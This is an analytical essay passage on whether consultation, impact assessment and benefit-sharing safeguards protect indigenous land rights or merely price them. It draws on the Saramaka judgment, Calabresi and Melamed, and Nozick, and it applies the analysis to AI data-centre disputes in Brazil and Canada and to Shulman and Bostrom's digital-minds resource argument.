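Schilling-Vacaflor and colleagues note that companies in many Latin American countries organise the public meetings on their own impact assessments. They cite case studies of mining in which such meetings gave people less opportunity to object and left them feeling excluded. Torres Wong objects to company-commissioned studies and argues that neutral experts should assess the damage. In her view, neither a company's study nor an agreement with a community should be enough to approve a harmful project.

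After the 2014 protests in Putumayo, Colombia, the parties agreed that government and civil-society teams would study the effects of an earlier expansion. The civil-society team found that the project fell short of international standards on contamination and health, and that Colombia's standards were lax. This suggests that an outside study can identify problems left unresolved when a project was licensed, although this team was probably not neutral.

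None of this evidence measures how much payment biases an assessor. A direct test would compare predictions with the damage that followed in similar projects, some assessed by consultants whom the company paid and some by independent experts. Without such a test, the conflict of interest is a good reason for caution but doesn't prove that the findings are false. BHP Billiton's consultant in Suriname wrote a critical report despite that conflict.

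Officials may also be biased when they review the study. Until 2015, Peru's energy and mining ministry approved impact assessments for industries whose investment it was trying to attract. Paying the assessors from a neutral fund would not have removed that conflict of interest.

### Do the procedures give people power or make projects look legitimate?

Torres Wong argues that consultation risks legitimising ecologically unsustainable projects. Once the talks turn to compensation, governments and companies can concentrate on obtaining an agreement, and the parties no longer discuss whether the mine should exist. Governments and companies can then cite the signed agreement to critics elsewhere as evidence that the people on the land have accepted the project.

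The Peruvian minutes support part of this charge. People used the consultations to ask for services that the state already owed them, and few asked it to respect their own plans for development. Schilling-Vacaflor and colleagues conclude from the earlier meetings that more thorough participation might be even more effective at persuading people to accept extraction. If so, better enforcement would not remove the problem and could make it worse.

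The best case for the safeguards is that they give people time, information, something to bargain with and a reason to go to court. The evidence is strongest for the last two, and comes from the cleanup clauses in the Peruvian agreements and the annulment of the contract for block 116. Delay helps too, but in these cases protests and lawsuits caused most of it, not the consultation timetable. The evidence that the safeguards inform people is weak, since communities were still asking for basic explanations when they had to decide.

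In Peru, several of the blocks from the years before the consultation law collapsed in conflict, while all eleven later oil and gas consultations ended in agreement. Consultation may have subdued the opposition or dealt with some of the complaints. But the places differed, and the commodity boom was over by about 2014, so companies had less reason to persist with a troublesome block. These studies have no comparison group of similar projects without consultation, so neither critics nor defenders of consultation can tell what the procedure itself changed.

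### Does title protect the forest?

The evidence on land title is stronger, because satellites recorded the forest before and after Brazil recognised many indigenous territories. Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, used images from 1982 to 2016 to compare land on either side of territorial borders. They also made use of differences in when the president gave each territory final approval. They found that deforestation fell significantly inside territories with full property rights, but found no such effect in territories without those rights. ENN's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest* gives the average reduction as 66 per cent.

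Comparing land on either side of a territory's border helps to rule out other explanations, because soil, roads and markets are likely to be similar. It provides less evidence about forest deep inside the territory, where fewer outsiders come. The result also applies more easily to loggers clearing land at the edge than to a mine that the state has licensed in the middle.

Later work supports this. Baragwanath, Bayi and Shinde (2023), in *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon*, argue that full property rights also help cleared forest grow back. Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest*, found that formal tenure also benefited forests in eastern Brazil, which are much more damaged than the Amazon. Only about 12 per cent of the original Atlantic Forest still stands,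 according to Inside Climate News.

Collective ownership may not be the only reason. Pacheco and Meyer (2022), in *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts*, compared six kinds of tenure, including indigenous land and the land of quilombolas, Afro-Brazilian communities with a history similar to the Saramaka's. In most settings, public land without clear title lost more forest than any of the alternatives, and even privatising it often reduced the loss. In a study of more than 35,000 private properties in the Brazilian state of Acre, owners with undisputed boundaries cleared less forest than those with overlapping claims (Virginia Tech, *Researchers find secure land rights protect the rainforest*, 2025).

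Part of the explanation is that people can gain from destroying forest when its ownership is unclear. In the Amazon, some people mine or log land illegally to show "productive use" and gain title to it, according to UC San Diego's account of the 2020 study. Suriname may not offer intruders the same reward, so collective title might save less forest there than in Brazil. But with title, Saramaka land would no longer legally be just state land.

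Baragwanath and her co-authors explain that full recognition in Brazil gives a people permanent possession of their land, but outsiders may still extract resources, only after consultation with the communities and the National Congress. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of secure possession and conditions on extraction, without separating their contributions. They do show that a land right allowing conditional extraction can protect a forest, which the consultation studies could not establish.

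Land title still needs enforcement. Silva-Junior, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure*, found that average deforestation in these territories was 195 per cent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2013–2018, as enforcement weakened. Titled territories may still have lost less forest than they would have without title, but a presidential decree alone could not keep loggers out.

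## Do the safeguards protect a right or set a price for it?

In Brazil, land rights seem to protect forest even though outsiders may extract resources there under certain conditions. It is less clear what such a right gives its holders. If a state may log a people's land after consulting them, assessing the likely damage and paying them, a critic can say that they own only a claim to payment and that the safeguards set the terms of a sale.

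Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, offer a way to test this charge. They point out that the law makes two decisions whenever people's interests conflict. It decides who should prevail, for instance whether a factory may pollute or its neighbours may breathe clean air. They call the winner's position an entitlement. The law also decides how to protect the entitlement, and it can do so in three ways:

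- Under a property rule, nobody may take the entitlement unless the holder agrees to sell it, at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a price that a public body sets. The holder may think the price too low but cannot stop the transfer.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, even to a willing buyer.

The same thing can have all three kinds of protection. A homeowner can refuse a neighbour's offer but has to accept the official price if the government takes the house by compulsory purchase, and the law may not recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

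### How well do the rules fit the judgment?

Once the Saramaka have title, they have something close to each kind of protection, depending on the project. Large projects need their consent, so a property rule covers them. Smaller projects can go ahead without their consent if the state meets the other conditions, including giving them a reasonable share of the benefits, which resembles a liability rule. The survival limit resembles an inalienability rule if, as seems likely, consent cannot lift it.

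The liability rule fits the safeguards least well. *Rethinking Legal Rights*, a 1986 article, explains that this rule lets people who value an entitlement more than its holder does force its transfer and pay damages, without negotiating first. The state, however, must first negotiate with the Saramaka in good faith, with the aim of reaching an agreement.

Payment alone is also not enough to justify a restriction. Article 21 requires the restriction to be necessary and proportionate, and it allows the state to deprive someone of property only for "public utility or social interest". The state owes the Saramaka a share of what the project earns, whereas under a liability rule it would pay for what they lose.

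When a factory pollutes a neighbour's land, a judge with no stake in the factory can set the damages. The Saramaka are at a disadvantage in this respect because the government that wants revenue from a concession makes the first valuation, and a judge becomes involved only if the Saramaka sue.

When a project does not require the Saramaka's consent, a liability rule protects their property, with added procedural requirements and a test of public need. These additions could greatly strengthen the protection, but the Court did not apply the test of public need to the concessions in this case.

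An inalienability rule also restricts the people it protects, as Calabresi and Melamed note. The Saramaka already have such a rule of their own, since no clan may sell its land, and two of the reasons the article gives for these rules apply to it. One is harm to third parties. Head captain Fonkie told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a sale by one clan would affect "the rights and life of all Saramaka people". The other is what Calabresi and Melamed call self-paternalism, when people bind themselves in advance against temptation. Without the rule, a captain who needed money could sell land that later generations of his clan will need.

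A ban that outsiders impose is harder to justify, because they have to claim to know better than the Saramaka what is good for the Saramaka.

### One project, two communities

Suppose a mine is worth $100 million to its developer after all costs except the payment to the community. Officials estimate the community's loss at $20 million and award it $25 million, so by their estimate the community gains $5 million overall.

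Suppose two communities might be in the mine's way. The first would accept the mine for 60. The second would accept no less than 150, because the mine would destroy its burial ground.

| Rule | Community that would accept 60 | Community that would accept nothing below 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability rule | Mine goes ahead for 25. Developer gains 75, community loses 35 | Mine goes ahead for 25. Developer gains 75, community loses 125 |
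| Property rule | Mine goes ahead at a price between 60 and 100. At 80, each side gains 20 | No mine, and nobody gains or loses |
| Inalienability rule | No mine, and nobody gains or loses | No mine, and nobody gains or loses |

Under the liability rule, the mine goes ahead in both places on the same terms. In the first, it still creates more value than it destroys, though part of the developer's profit comes at the community's expense. In the second, it destroys 50 more than it creates, and the ministry would not notice because its own figures show both sides gaining.

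The property rule also produces a price, but the owner may refuse any offer. The first community can bargain for a share of the gain. The second turns the developer down because the developer cannot afford 150. Asking the owners therefore reveals a difference between the communities that the officials' estimate missed. The inalienability rule protects the second community no better than the property rule does, and it prevents the first from making a deal it wants.

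The bad estimate is part of the problem. If the officials had known each community's true valuation and set the prices at 60 and 150, the developer would have gone ahead in the first case and given up in the second. But in the first case the developer would have kept the whole surplus of 40, and the community would have been only as well off as without the mine.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to letting people take things as long as they pay full compensation. He defined full compensation as leaving the owner no worse off than before, so such a system fixes every sale at the price most favourable to the buyer. He could see no reason why one side should get all the benefit of an exchange.

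Benefit-sharing can correct this for the first community, which would do as well with 80 per cent of what the mine is worth to its developer as it would from a bargain at 80. But no share can make up for the second community's loss, because even the whole 100 would leave it 50 worse off.

If the developer had the right to dig, the second community would probably also be unable to pay 150, or even 100, to stop the mine. Calabresi and Melamed explain that the initial decision about who gets the entitlement makes one side richer and so affects the bargain that follows. Before 2007 the Saramaka were in this weaker position because Surinamese law gave them no property in the land that they could refuse to sell, so even a liability rule was an improvement for them.

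The right to refuse does not guarantee a good bargain. *Indian Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, argues that extractive industries infringe indigenous rights partly because of an imbalance of power. A community without a clinic might accept 60 for a loss it would otherwise value at 90. Another might accept 61 because nobody has told it that the mine is worth 100. Information about a project's effects and profits therefore matters even where the people can say no.

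### The argument that the safeguards only set a price

The judgment gives some support to the charge that the safeguards set a price for the right. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights derived benefit-sharing from the right to compensation and described it as "a form of reasonable equitable compensation" for the exploitation of the land, so the payment is for a loss that the state may impose.

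Money, however, cannot adequately compensate for some losses. Antkowiak gives the example of a small operation that would devastate a community by destroying a sacred site, but would not require the community's consent under the 2007 judgment. He cites *Lyng* (1988), a United States case about a plan to build a short road through places sacred to Native Americans. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the road only "marginally useful".

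A large enough gain can also cover the official price. If the gold under the burial ground becomes worth 1,000 instead of 100, the developer can pay the award of 25 more easily, and the government can argue more convincingly that the country needs the mine. The people's attachment to the place is then less likely to stop the project, even though it has not changed.

Nozick's distinction between goals and side constraints explains what is wrong with this. If respect for rights is only a goal, a government may violate one person's rights to prevent more violations elsewhere. A side constraint forbids the violation whatever it would achieve. Nozick bases such constraints on the separateness of people's lives. When one person loses something for the benefit of others, no larger being exists that both suffers the loss and enjoys the benefit. In Suriname, some people in Paramaribo gain from a concession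 and the people along the creek lose, so it does not simply make "the country" better off.

Nozick also considers constraints that a big enough gain can override. If someone lends you a tool on condition that you do not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a set amount, your use of it is limited, but Nozick says it is still a tool. Saramaka land is in much the same position when a project falls below the consent threshold, since the state may use the land if its reasons are strong enough. Only a constraint that nobody may override, such as the survival limit, prevents a thing from being a tool in that respect.

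The comparison has weaknesses. Nozick was writing about how to treat persons, not forests, though the Court's reasoning narrows this gap by protecting the land for the sake of the people's survival and identity. He also wrote about individuals rather than peoples. If eleven clans agreed to a mine that ruined the twelfth clan's creek, members of the twelfth could use his argument against the other Saramaka as well as against the state.

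Nozick did not hold the strict view consistently either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, one chapter of his book allows some boundary crossings without consent if the person responsible pays due compensation, which amounts to a liability rule. A later chapter leaves the decision to the owner, as under a property rule.

The encyclopedia also explains that the liability rule works like a property rule when due compensation is impossible, because no one may then cross the boundary without consent.

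If no payment could make up for the loss of a burial ground, the state cannot meet its duty to compensate, so it should need consent even for a small mine. This may be the best argument for extending the consent requirement, because a government can accept it without believing that rights are absolute. The 2024 judgment against Nicaragua moved in this direction by linking consent to what is fundamental to a community's way of life.

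Compensation also leaves out a harm that people suffer in advance. Nozick thought that people suffer from knowing that others may use them and upset their plans, even if they will be paid for it. A Saramaka family deciding whether to clear a new garden has to consider that the ministry may license the surrounding forest for logging next year, and it faces this risk even if no logger ever comes.

### Is property the wrong basis?

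Antkowiak traces much of the weakness to Article 21, which allows states to interfere with property in many circumstances. He considers even compensation uncertain, because the Court has not clearly distinguished interference from deprivation, which requires compensation. In *Chaparro-Álvarez v. Ecuador* (2007), it treated the failure to return a company's seized property as interference, but the failure to return a private car as deprivation.

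In *Salvador-Chiriboga v. Ecuador* (2008), a case about expropriated land, the Court held that compensation should reflect both market value and a "fair balance" between the owner's interest and the general interest. Antkowiak thinks this makes the amount partly arbitrary.

The Saramaka judgment avoids the first difficulty, because the Court extended compensation to the loss of regular use and enjoyment, but it makes the second worse. Saramaka law forbids the sale of land, so there is no market value to start from.

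Sergio García-Ramírez, who was president of the Court when it decided the Saramaka case, had warned a year earlier in *Sawhoyamaxa* that putting indigenous ownership on the same footing as ownership under civil law could prove "extremely disadvantageous" to indigenous people. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court has nevertheless analysed indigenous self-determination mostly through the right to property.

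Basing the right on a different article of the American Convention would not necessarily remove the price. Courts also award money for violations of the right to life, and a government could still decide that a mine was worth the award. It matters more whether the state may lawfully cause the loss against the people's wishes. Property law can forbid that too, as it does when a private buyer wants a house and the owner refuses to sell.

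### When a breach costs only money

A state can turn a property rule into a liability rule by breaking it. If a government can ignore a refusal and pay damages years later, it has in effect taken the resource for an amount set by a judge. Antkowiak calls a violation "a small price to pay for a literal gold mine". Suriname has reportedly granted concessions on untitled Saramaka land without the consent that the Court required.

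Nozick sets out when such behaviour pays. In his account, penalties are unlikely to deter someone if

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance of getting caught, G is the gain, C is the compensation, D is the personal and social costs of a trial, and E is the cost of the proceedings. Suppose the gain is 100, the compensation is 25, D and E together come to 10, and the chance of getting caught is one half. The expected cost is then 17.5 and the expected gain is 50. At these odds, the total cost of getting caught would have to exceed 100 to deter anyone.

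The formula assumes that an offender who gets caught loses the gain. But the Court did not order Suriname or the loggers to hand over what they had earned from the timber. If the offender keeps the 100, paying a total of 35 is worthwhile even when losing the lawsuit is certain.

In reality the company takes much of the gain while the state pays the damages. A government that collected only 30 in fees and taxes would lose money if it were certain to pay 35 in damages, but would gain on average if the chance of paying were one half. In either case, the company would have no reason to hold back unless the state recovered the damages from it.

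The Court's other orders make this calculation less favourable to the state. An order to grant title to the whole territory is worth far more to the Saramaka than US$675,000, and it would take away much of the government's control over future concessions. But the order has little effect on a ministry that does not expect to carry it out.

Calabresi and Melamed assume that enforcing a property rule may require criminal penalties, because a price alone would encourage people to take things and pay for them. For concessions, a judge could cancel any permit that lacked the required consent and make the holder surrender the profits. Suriname's Act of 2026 already makes such permits void, though only near villages.

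### Does every limited right have a price?

Defenders of the judgment can answer that almost every right has limits, and that a right can give way to a public need without being only a price. The state can take a home to build a road, but few people would say that homeowners do not own their homes. Owners can still live in their homes, exclude strangers and refuse private buyers.

This shows that a conditional right can be real, though not that the Saramaka's right is as secure as a homeowner's. A family that loses its house can usually buy another one nearby, but the Saramaka cannot buy another territory that holds their ancestors' graves and the history of their escape from slavery.

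Even for ordinary land, the official price may be too low. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, an owner says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or sentimentally attached to the land, but the official price ignores any such attachment. Officials who value Saramaka land do not even have sales of similar plots to go by.

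Homeowners also have more political protection than tribal communities. Voters know that if their government can take houses, it could take theirs, so they have a reason to insist on fair rules. Most Surinamers do not live on tribal land and have little reason to fear a logging concession near their homes.

Another reply is that the procedure can change the outcome. In the example, officials put the second community's loss at 20 because they did not know about the burial ground. An impact assessment made with the community's help could raise the estimate to 150, and the ministry would then find it hard to defend a mine worth 100. Or the developer could move the pit away from the graves, which might reduce the loss to 60 and make an agreement possible. A bare liability rule does not require the discussions that could lead to either result.

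This reply depends on the ministry acting on what it learns. The evidence from Peru is mixed. One oil block changed shape after a community objected, but other communities signed agreements they did not understand. If officials have already decided, consultation may delay a project without changing its price or its effects.

The survival limit is a better answer, because the state cannot cross it by paying or by following a procedure. But the loss of a burial ground would not come close to crossing it.

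### Would a ban serve the communities better?

A complete ban on extraction would not set a price for the right, but it would stop the Saramaka from using their own resources, including the timber that captain Cesar Adjako wanted his children to go on cutting. In the example, the first community would lose its gain of 20 under a ban.

A ban could also force communities into a role that others chose for them. Antkowiak describes a "cultural script" in which indigenous peoples have to follow old customs, guard nature and stay out of the market economy. Traditional ways of making a living may no longer support everyone, and a community might reasonably decide to mine part of its land or even sell it. He objects to the Court's reliance on property partly because a community that does so may endanger the other rights the Court has tied to the land.

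A ban might also benefit people elsewhere at the communities' expense. Calabresi and Melamed warn that a ban on sales often makes some people richer and others poorer, whatever the reason for the ban. If the law forbade the Saramaka to cut any trees, the rest of the world would benefit from the stored carbon and the wildlife without paying for them, while the Saramaka would lose the income from logging.

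These are good reasons to reject a ban on extraction, but they do not support extraction against the people's wishes. A rule requiring consent for every project would still let Adjako cut his timber and the first community have its mine. The Court reasoned in paragraphs 126 and 127 that Article 21 should not prevent the state from granting "any type of concession". A general consent requirement would not have prevented this, because the state could still have granted every concession the Saramaka agreed to.

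To take a resource despite its owners' refusal, a government has to argue that the public needs it so badly that the refusal should not count. Article 21 leaves room for that argument, but the government has to make it for each mine. The wish of some communities to develop their land does not justify mining the land of a community that refuses.

### The holdout problem

The main economic argument against requiring consent is that owners, each holding out for a higher price, may block a project that would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with Guidacres, an imaginary tract that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people wants the land for a park and would pay $100 per person, or $10 million.

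A sale could make everyone better off. But the owners can guess that the town would pay more than $8 million, and if enough of them hold out for over $10,000 a parcel, the total price exceeds what the town will pay and the park isn't created. Under a liability rule, the town could take the land at an official price, so holdouts couldn't block the park.

Some governments object to indigenous consent because they see it as a veto, but Calabresi and Melamed use the same word for ordinary ownership. They write that a property rule "gives the seller a veto if the buyer does not offer enough".

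The Guidacres problem is much smaller when the owners decide together. Suppose each of the twelve Saramaka clans could block a mine worth 100, and each would accept as little as 5. A total price of 60 would satisfy them all, but if each demanded 9, the total would be 108 and the mine would not go ahead. When the Saramaka negotiate as one people, the developer faces a single seller. That seller can still ask for too much, but no clan can gain by waiting until the others have signed. Recognising the Saramaka as a legal person would therefore help developers as well as the Saramaka.

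A refusal may also be sincere. One community might demand 99 although it would accept 60, and the developer might walk away. Another might refuse 99 because it would lose far more than that. An official who sees only the refusal cannot easily tell whether it is a bluff, and a rule that overrides every refusal to prevent bluffing also overrides sincere refusals.

Which mistake matters more depends on how common each kind of community is and how often bargaining fails. Suppose bargaining with communities of the first kind fails a quarter of the time, and each failure loses a surplus of 40. The liability rule avoids that loss, but it loses 50 whenever it forces a mine on a community of the second kind. The property rule then produces more total value if more than one community in six is of the second kind. Even if every negotiation failed, the property rule would still produce more if more than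 four in nine were of the second kind.

These proportions depend on invented figures, and nobody knows the real ones. They also count only the total value. Under the liability rule, the first community would lose 35 every time, even though the project creates a surplus.

The dispute over efficiency has continued among legal scholars since 1972. *Optional Law in Property* recounts that later writers developed new kinds of liability rules and claimed these were superior to property rules. Several property scholars replied that the examples in this work do not come from property law, where property rules should be the default.

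The holdout argument is strongest for projects that must cross many owners' land, such as a railway or a power line. One refusal in the middle can make the rest of the route useless, so each owner has a lot of bargaining power. A mine or a logging concession usually involves fewer owners, and the company can often look for ore or timber elsewhere. The state may still have a good case for overriding a refusal if only one deposit exists and the public urgently needs it, but it should have to prove both.

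### Which parts of the judgment resist the charge?

If the safeguards protect a right, a people's refusal should not count for less just because someone can now make more money from their land. Suppose the mine becomes worth 1,000 to its developer, its harm stays the same, and the second community still refuses.

If the project needs consent, the community's refusal stands. The developer can now afford to offer 150, or even 500, and the community may change its mind, but no official can accept the offer on its behalf. The consent requirement is therefore a property rule. It protects the people in practice only if breaking it costs more than it earns, and so far Suriname has had little reason to expect a cost that high.

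The charge that the safeguards set a price for the right applies even less to the survival limit, which holds however large the gain and whatever price the people would accept. Its weakness is that it covers only the most extreme harm.

Below the consent threshold, a more valuable resource makes a project easier for the state to justify, because the proportionality test weighs the public benefit against the people's loss. The necessity test can work against the state, because avoidable damage such as the blocked creeks is unnecessary however much the timber is worth, and a richer project can better afford proper bridges. A judge who took the necessity test seriously would use it to protect the Saramaka only from damage that care could prevent.

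Consultation and impact assessment do not set a price, and they may persuade a ministry to change its mind, but they give the people no final say. Benefit-sharing does set a price, which is good when the people have agreed to the project and want payment for it. The criticism that the safeguards put a price on the right is correct where payment replaces agreement. If a small mine would destroy a burial ground, the 2007 judgment allows the state to hear the families' objections, pay them a share of the profits and let the company dig, unless a judge finds the mine unnecessary or disproportionate.

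## What could the safeguards do when the resources are wanted for AI?

Demand for AI can make land, power and water worth far more to outsiders, which can make it easier for a state to justify projects below the consent threshold. An ordinary data centre may draw 10 to 25 megawatts, according to International Energy Agency figures in Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026). One built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more, as much as 100,000 households use.

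In Brazil, nearly 80 per cent of the districts where data centres are planned overlap with traditional lands, according to the Pulitzer Center's summary of an analysis by The Intercept Brasil and Mongabay. A district is much larger than a building site, so the share of data centres built on such land may be far lower, but disputes are likely to be common.

### The Anacé and the data centre at Caucaia

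The Anacé traditionally occupy land in Caucaia and São Gonçalo do Amarante, near Fortaleza in north-eastern Brazil, according to Levi (2026, *Povo Anacé denuncia violações de direitos com instalação de data center*). Since January 2026 the company Omnia has been building a data centre in Caucaia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Monteiro (2026, *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*) puts the site at about 70 hectares and the planned investment at 200 billion reais (roughly US$40 billion) by 2035.

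According to fDi Intelligence's *TikTok's massive data centre in Brazil raises concerns* (2026), TikTok says that the centre will serve only its app, for users outside Brazil, and will not train AI. The dispute is still a fair test of the safeguards, because a data centre needs land, power and water whatever its servers are used for. Brazil has accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, so the court could apply the Saramaka safeguards if the case reached it.

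In August 2025 the Anacé asked federal authorities to halt the planned data center (Rest of World, *Indigenous group in Brazil takes TikTok to court over planned data center*, 2025). Officials had not consulted the Anacé because the group did not officially own the land (People of Color in Tech, *An Indigenous Group In Brazil Is Planning To Take TikTok To Court*, 2025). The Court had already rejected this excuse in its 2024 judgment against Nicaragua.

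That December, Funai, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, asked the state environmental agency, Semace, to suspend the installation licence for lack of consultation. The companies replied that they were complying strictly with environmental law and Semace's requirements, according to Folha de São Paulo's *FUNAI requests suspension of TikTok data centre licence* (2025). Their reply does not address Funai's complaint, because a company can meet all of a licensing agency's requirements without a consultation if the agency never asks for one.

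Chief Roberto Anacé gave his people's account at a Senate hearing in August 2026 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026). He said that the Anacé learned what the project was from a news headline. They had written their own protocol for consultations, and he had given it to all the government offices concerned, but nobody followed it. The company and the state invited them to talk only after they had twice shut down the building site. They were then offered a document to sign, and refused because he thought it would take away even their right to complain. No company spoke at the hearing, so this is one side's version. If it is accurate, the talks came too late to count as prior consultation.

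Semace accepted a simplified environmental report as the impact assessment, saying that the rules have no specific category for data centres. The main dispute is about water. Omnia says that its closed cooling system will use less than 30 cubic metres a day, even at peak demand. But Rárisson Sampaio of Inesc, a Brazilian research institute, told the senators that the plans had changed from closed cooling to reused water, and that this was followed by an application for new wells, which would compete with the local supply. Another witness, André Lucas Fernandes of the technology institute IP.rec, said that closed cooling saves water by using more electricity. A full study could check both claims. It would also have to count later projects, since *A grande caixa preta da campanha eleitoral do Ceará* (Linhares, 2026) reports that the plan submitted to Brazil's competition authority covers five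 data centres.

Linhares estimates that the complex will provide about 3,800 direct and indirect jobs during construction and about 550 once it is running. These jobs are not a share of the benefits in the Saramaka sense, because they may go to anyone and the Anacé have not agreed to them as compensation. The chief told the senators that his shaman had asked him to charge the builders for the damage to "our nature, our spirituality". It might be possible to put a partial value on the damage to nature, but it is hard to see how anyone would price the damage to spirituality.

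### Is prior consultation possible after construction?

In September 2026 federal prosecutors and public defenders sued Omnia and Semace. They asked the court to block the operating licence until the state has consulted the Anacé and a full impact study is complete. The judge's first order added the state of Ceará and the municipality of Caucaia as defendants, according to Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok* (2026). Semace said it had not yet received formal notice of the suit.

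The suit did not target construction. Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026) reports that an Omnia director said the demands concerned only the operating phase and that he expected no delay to the opening planned for July 2027. By mid-September the structure of the first building was complete. Four civil society groups asked for an immediate halt to construction, arguing that continuing to build before a final ruling could make the damage harder to reverse (Fischer, 2026, *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok*).

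The four groups' position is closer to the Saramaka judgment, which requires the assessment before the state grants the concession. Once two buildings of more than 70,000 square metres each are standing, a consultation can still change how the centre uses water, but it can hardly change the decision to put the centre there. A judge may be more willing to withhold an operating licence than to stop construction, which may be why the prosecutors chose their demand. But refusing the licence will become more expensive with every month of building.

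It is unclear whether the state would need the Anacé's consent, because the Court did not say what makes a project large. The data centre's seventy hectares would be a small area for a mine or a logging concession. But the Brazilian consumer organisation Idec estimates in its *Contribuição sobre tecnologias relacionadas às mudanças climáticas* that the centre would use as much energy as 2.2 million people. The Court wrote the phrase "a large part of their territory" in its 2007 judgment with forests and mines in mind, and it fits a data centre badly because a building on a small plot can strain the water and power of a whole region. The Court's 2024 wording, about actions of fundamental importance to a community's well-being, would help the Anacé more if they could show a threat to their water.

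Fernandes proposed a rule that would be easier to apply. Any data centre above 10 megawatts would be treated as potentially causing significant environmental damage and would need a full impact study. The Caucaia centre, with an initial 200 megawatts, is twenty times that threshold. A legislature could define the consent threshold the same way, as long as it also counted related projects together so that developers couldn't avoid the rule by building in units of nine megawatts.

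### Cree nations in Alberta

Wonder Valley is a planned group of data centres in Alberta, Canada, with its own gas-fired power supply. The investor Kevin O'Leary is promoting the project, which has an estimated cost of 70 billion Canadian dollars. In January 2025 Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected in an open letter to Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith. He wrote that nobody had consulted his nation about a project in its traditional territory, and he was worried about the water it would take.

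Canada has not ratified the American Convention, so the Saramaka judgment does not bind it, but Canada's own constitutional law imposes a duty to consult. The main difference is timing. The Saramaka rules require the state to consult in the early stages of a plan. A government that promotes a project to investors before anyone has applied for a permit has not formally decided anything, but it has made the project harder to refuse later.

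Another Cree nation in Alberta, the Woodland Cree First Nation, plans to build a 650-megawatt data centre that will use an idle power plant, and it holds 51 per cent of the project, according to Mongabay. This goes well beyond benefit-sharing, since a majority owner normally has a say in how the project is run. Ownership is also riskier than a fixed payment, because an owner loses money if demand for computing falls. The two nations' positions are compatible, since a rule requiring each nation's consent would let the Woodland Cree build and the Sturgeon Lake Cree refuse.

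Several tribes in the United States, including the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, have passed moratoriums on data centres. A moratorium refuses projects in advance, so no ministry has to decide first whether a project is large enough to need consent. It only works on land where the tribe can make the rules, which the Anacé and the Saramaka cannot yet do. In February 2026, the Inter-American Commission's special rapporteur on economic, social, cultural and environmental rights issued a statement on data centres, which is not a ruling of the Court. The statement called on states to stop new data centres until they have adopted rules that respect rights, according to Derechos Digitales' *Input on technologies related to climate change* (2026). A witness at the Brazilian hearing described the call more narrowly, as one for temporary moratoriums where there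 are serious risks.

### What if AI systems were the beneficiaries?

In all these disputes, people want the resources, even if they want them for machines. By contrast, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom ask in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) what humans would owe to digital minds (minds that run on computers) if those minds had well-being that mattered morally.

Some digital minds might be super-beneficiaries, meaning they would gain far more well-being from a given resource than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways this could happen. A digital mind might run much faster than a brain and so fit more experience into each year. It might need only a little electricity, while a human needs food and a house. Its pleasures might be more intense than any human's. It might also be easy to copy, so the resources for one human life could support a great many digital ones.

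Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gets more well-being from resources than anyone else does. If only total well-being counts, everyone should give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility that engineers might one day build one. Their argument applies only if computers can have well-being, and nobody knows whether they can.

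They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. They conclude that such a compromise is attractive to people who are unsure which moral view is right.

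The human side of this bargain depends entirely on growth:

| Growth in total resources | Value of a 0.01 per cent share, compared with everything humans have today |
|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 per cent |
| 10,000-fold | The same |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100 times as much |

If humans handed over their resources first and the growth then fell short, they would be poorer than before, perhaps disastrously. The Saramaka would run the same risk if they gave up a forest for a share of a logger's future profits.

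No published work appears to apply the Saramaka judgment to transfers of resources from humans to AI systems, so the rest of this section argues by analogy. Humanity takes the place of the Saramaka, and a proposal to transfer 99.99 per cent of all resources to AI takes the place of a concession.

### Whose interest is the public interest?

Article 21 allows the state to restrict property in the interest of society. If digital minds are not part of that society, a government can justify a transfer of resources to them only by citing what humans would gain from it. If they are part of it and are super-beneficiaries, their gain will outweigh almost any human loss, so a proportionality test that simply compares the two will favour the transfer.

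AI systems currently have no rights under the American Convention, since Article 1 defines a person as "every human being". States could change that definition, but they would then also need to decide whether a greater capacity for well-being gives someone a stronger claim to property. Human rights law has never ranked humans' claims on that basis. For example, a logger does not gain a right to the forest just because he would enjoy the money from it more than the Saramaka enjoy living there.

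The analogy is weakest on enforcement. The Saramaka could take Suriname to a court that neither of them controlled, and Suriname still mostly did not comply. Humanity and the AI systems it might bargain with have no such court. The safeguards would have to work through human governments, companies and judges, and some of these might gain a great deal from the transfer.

### How would each safeguard work?

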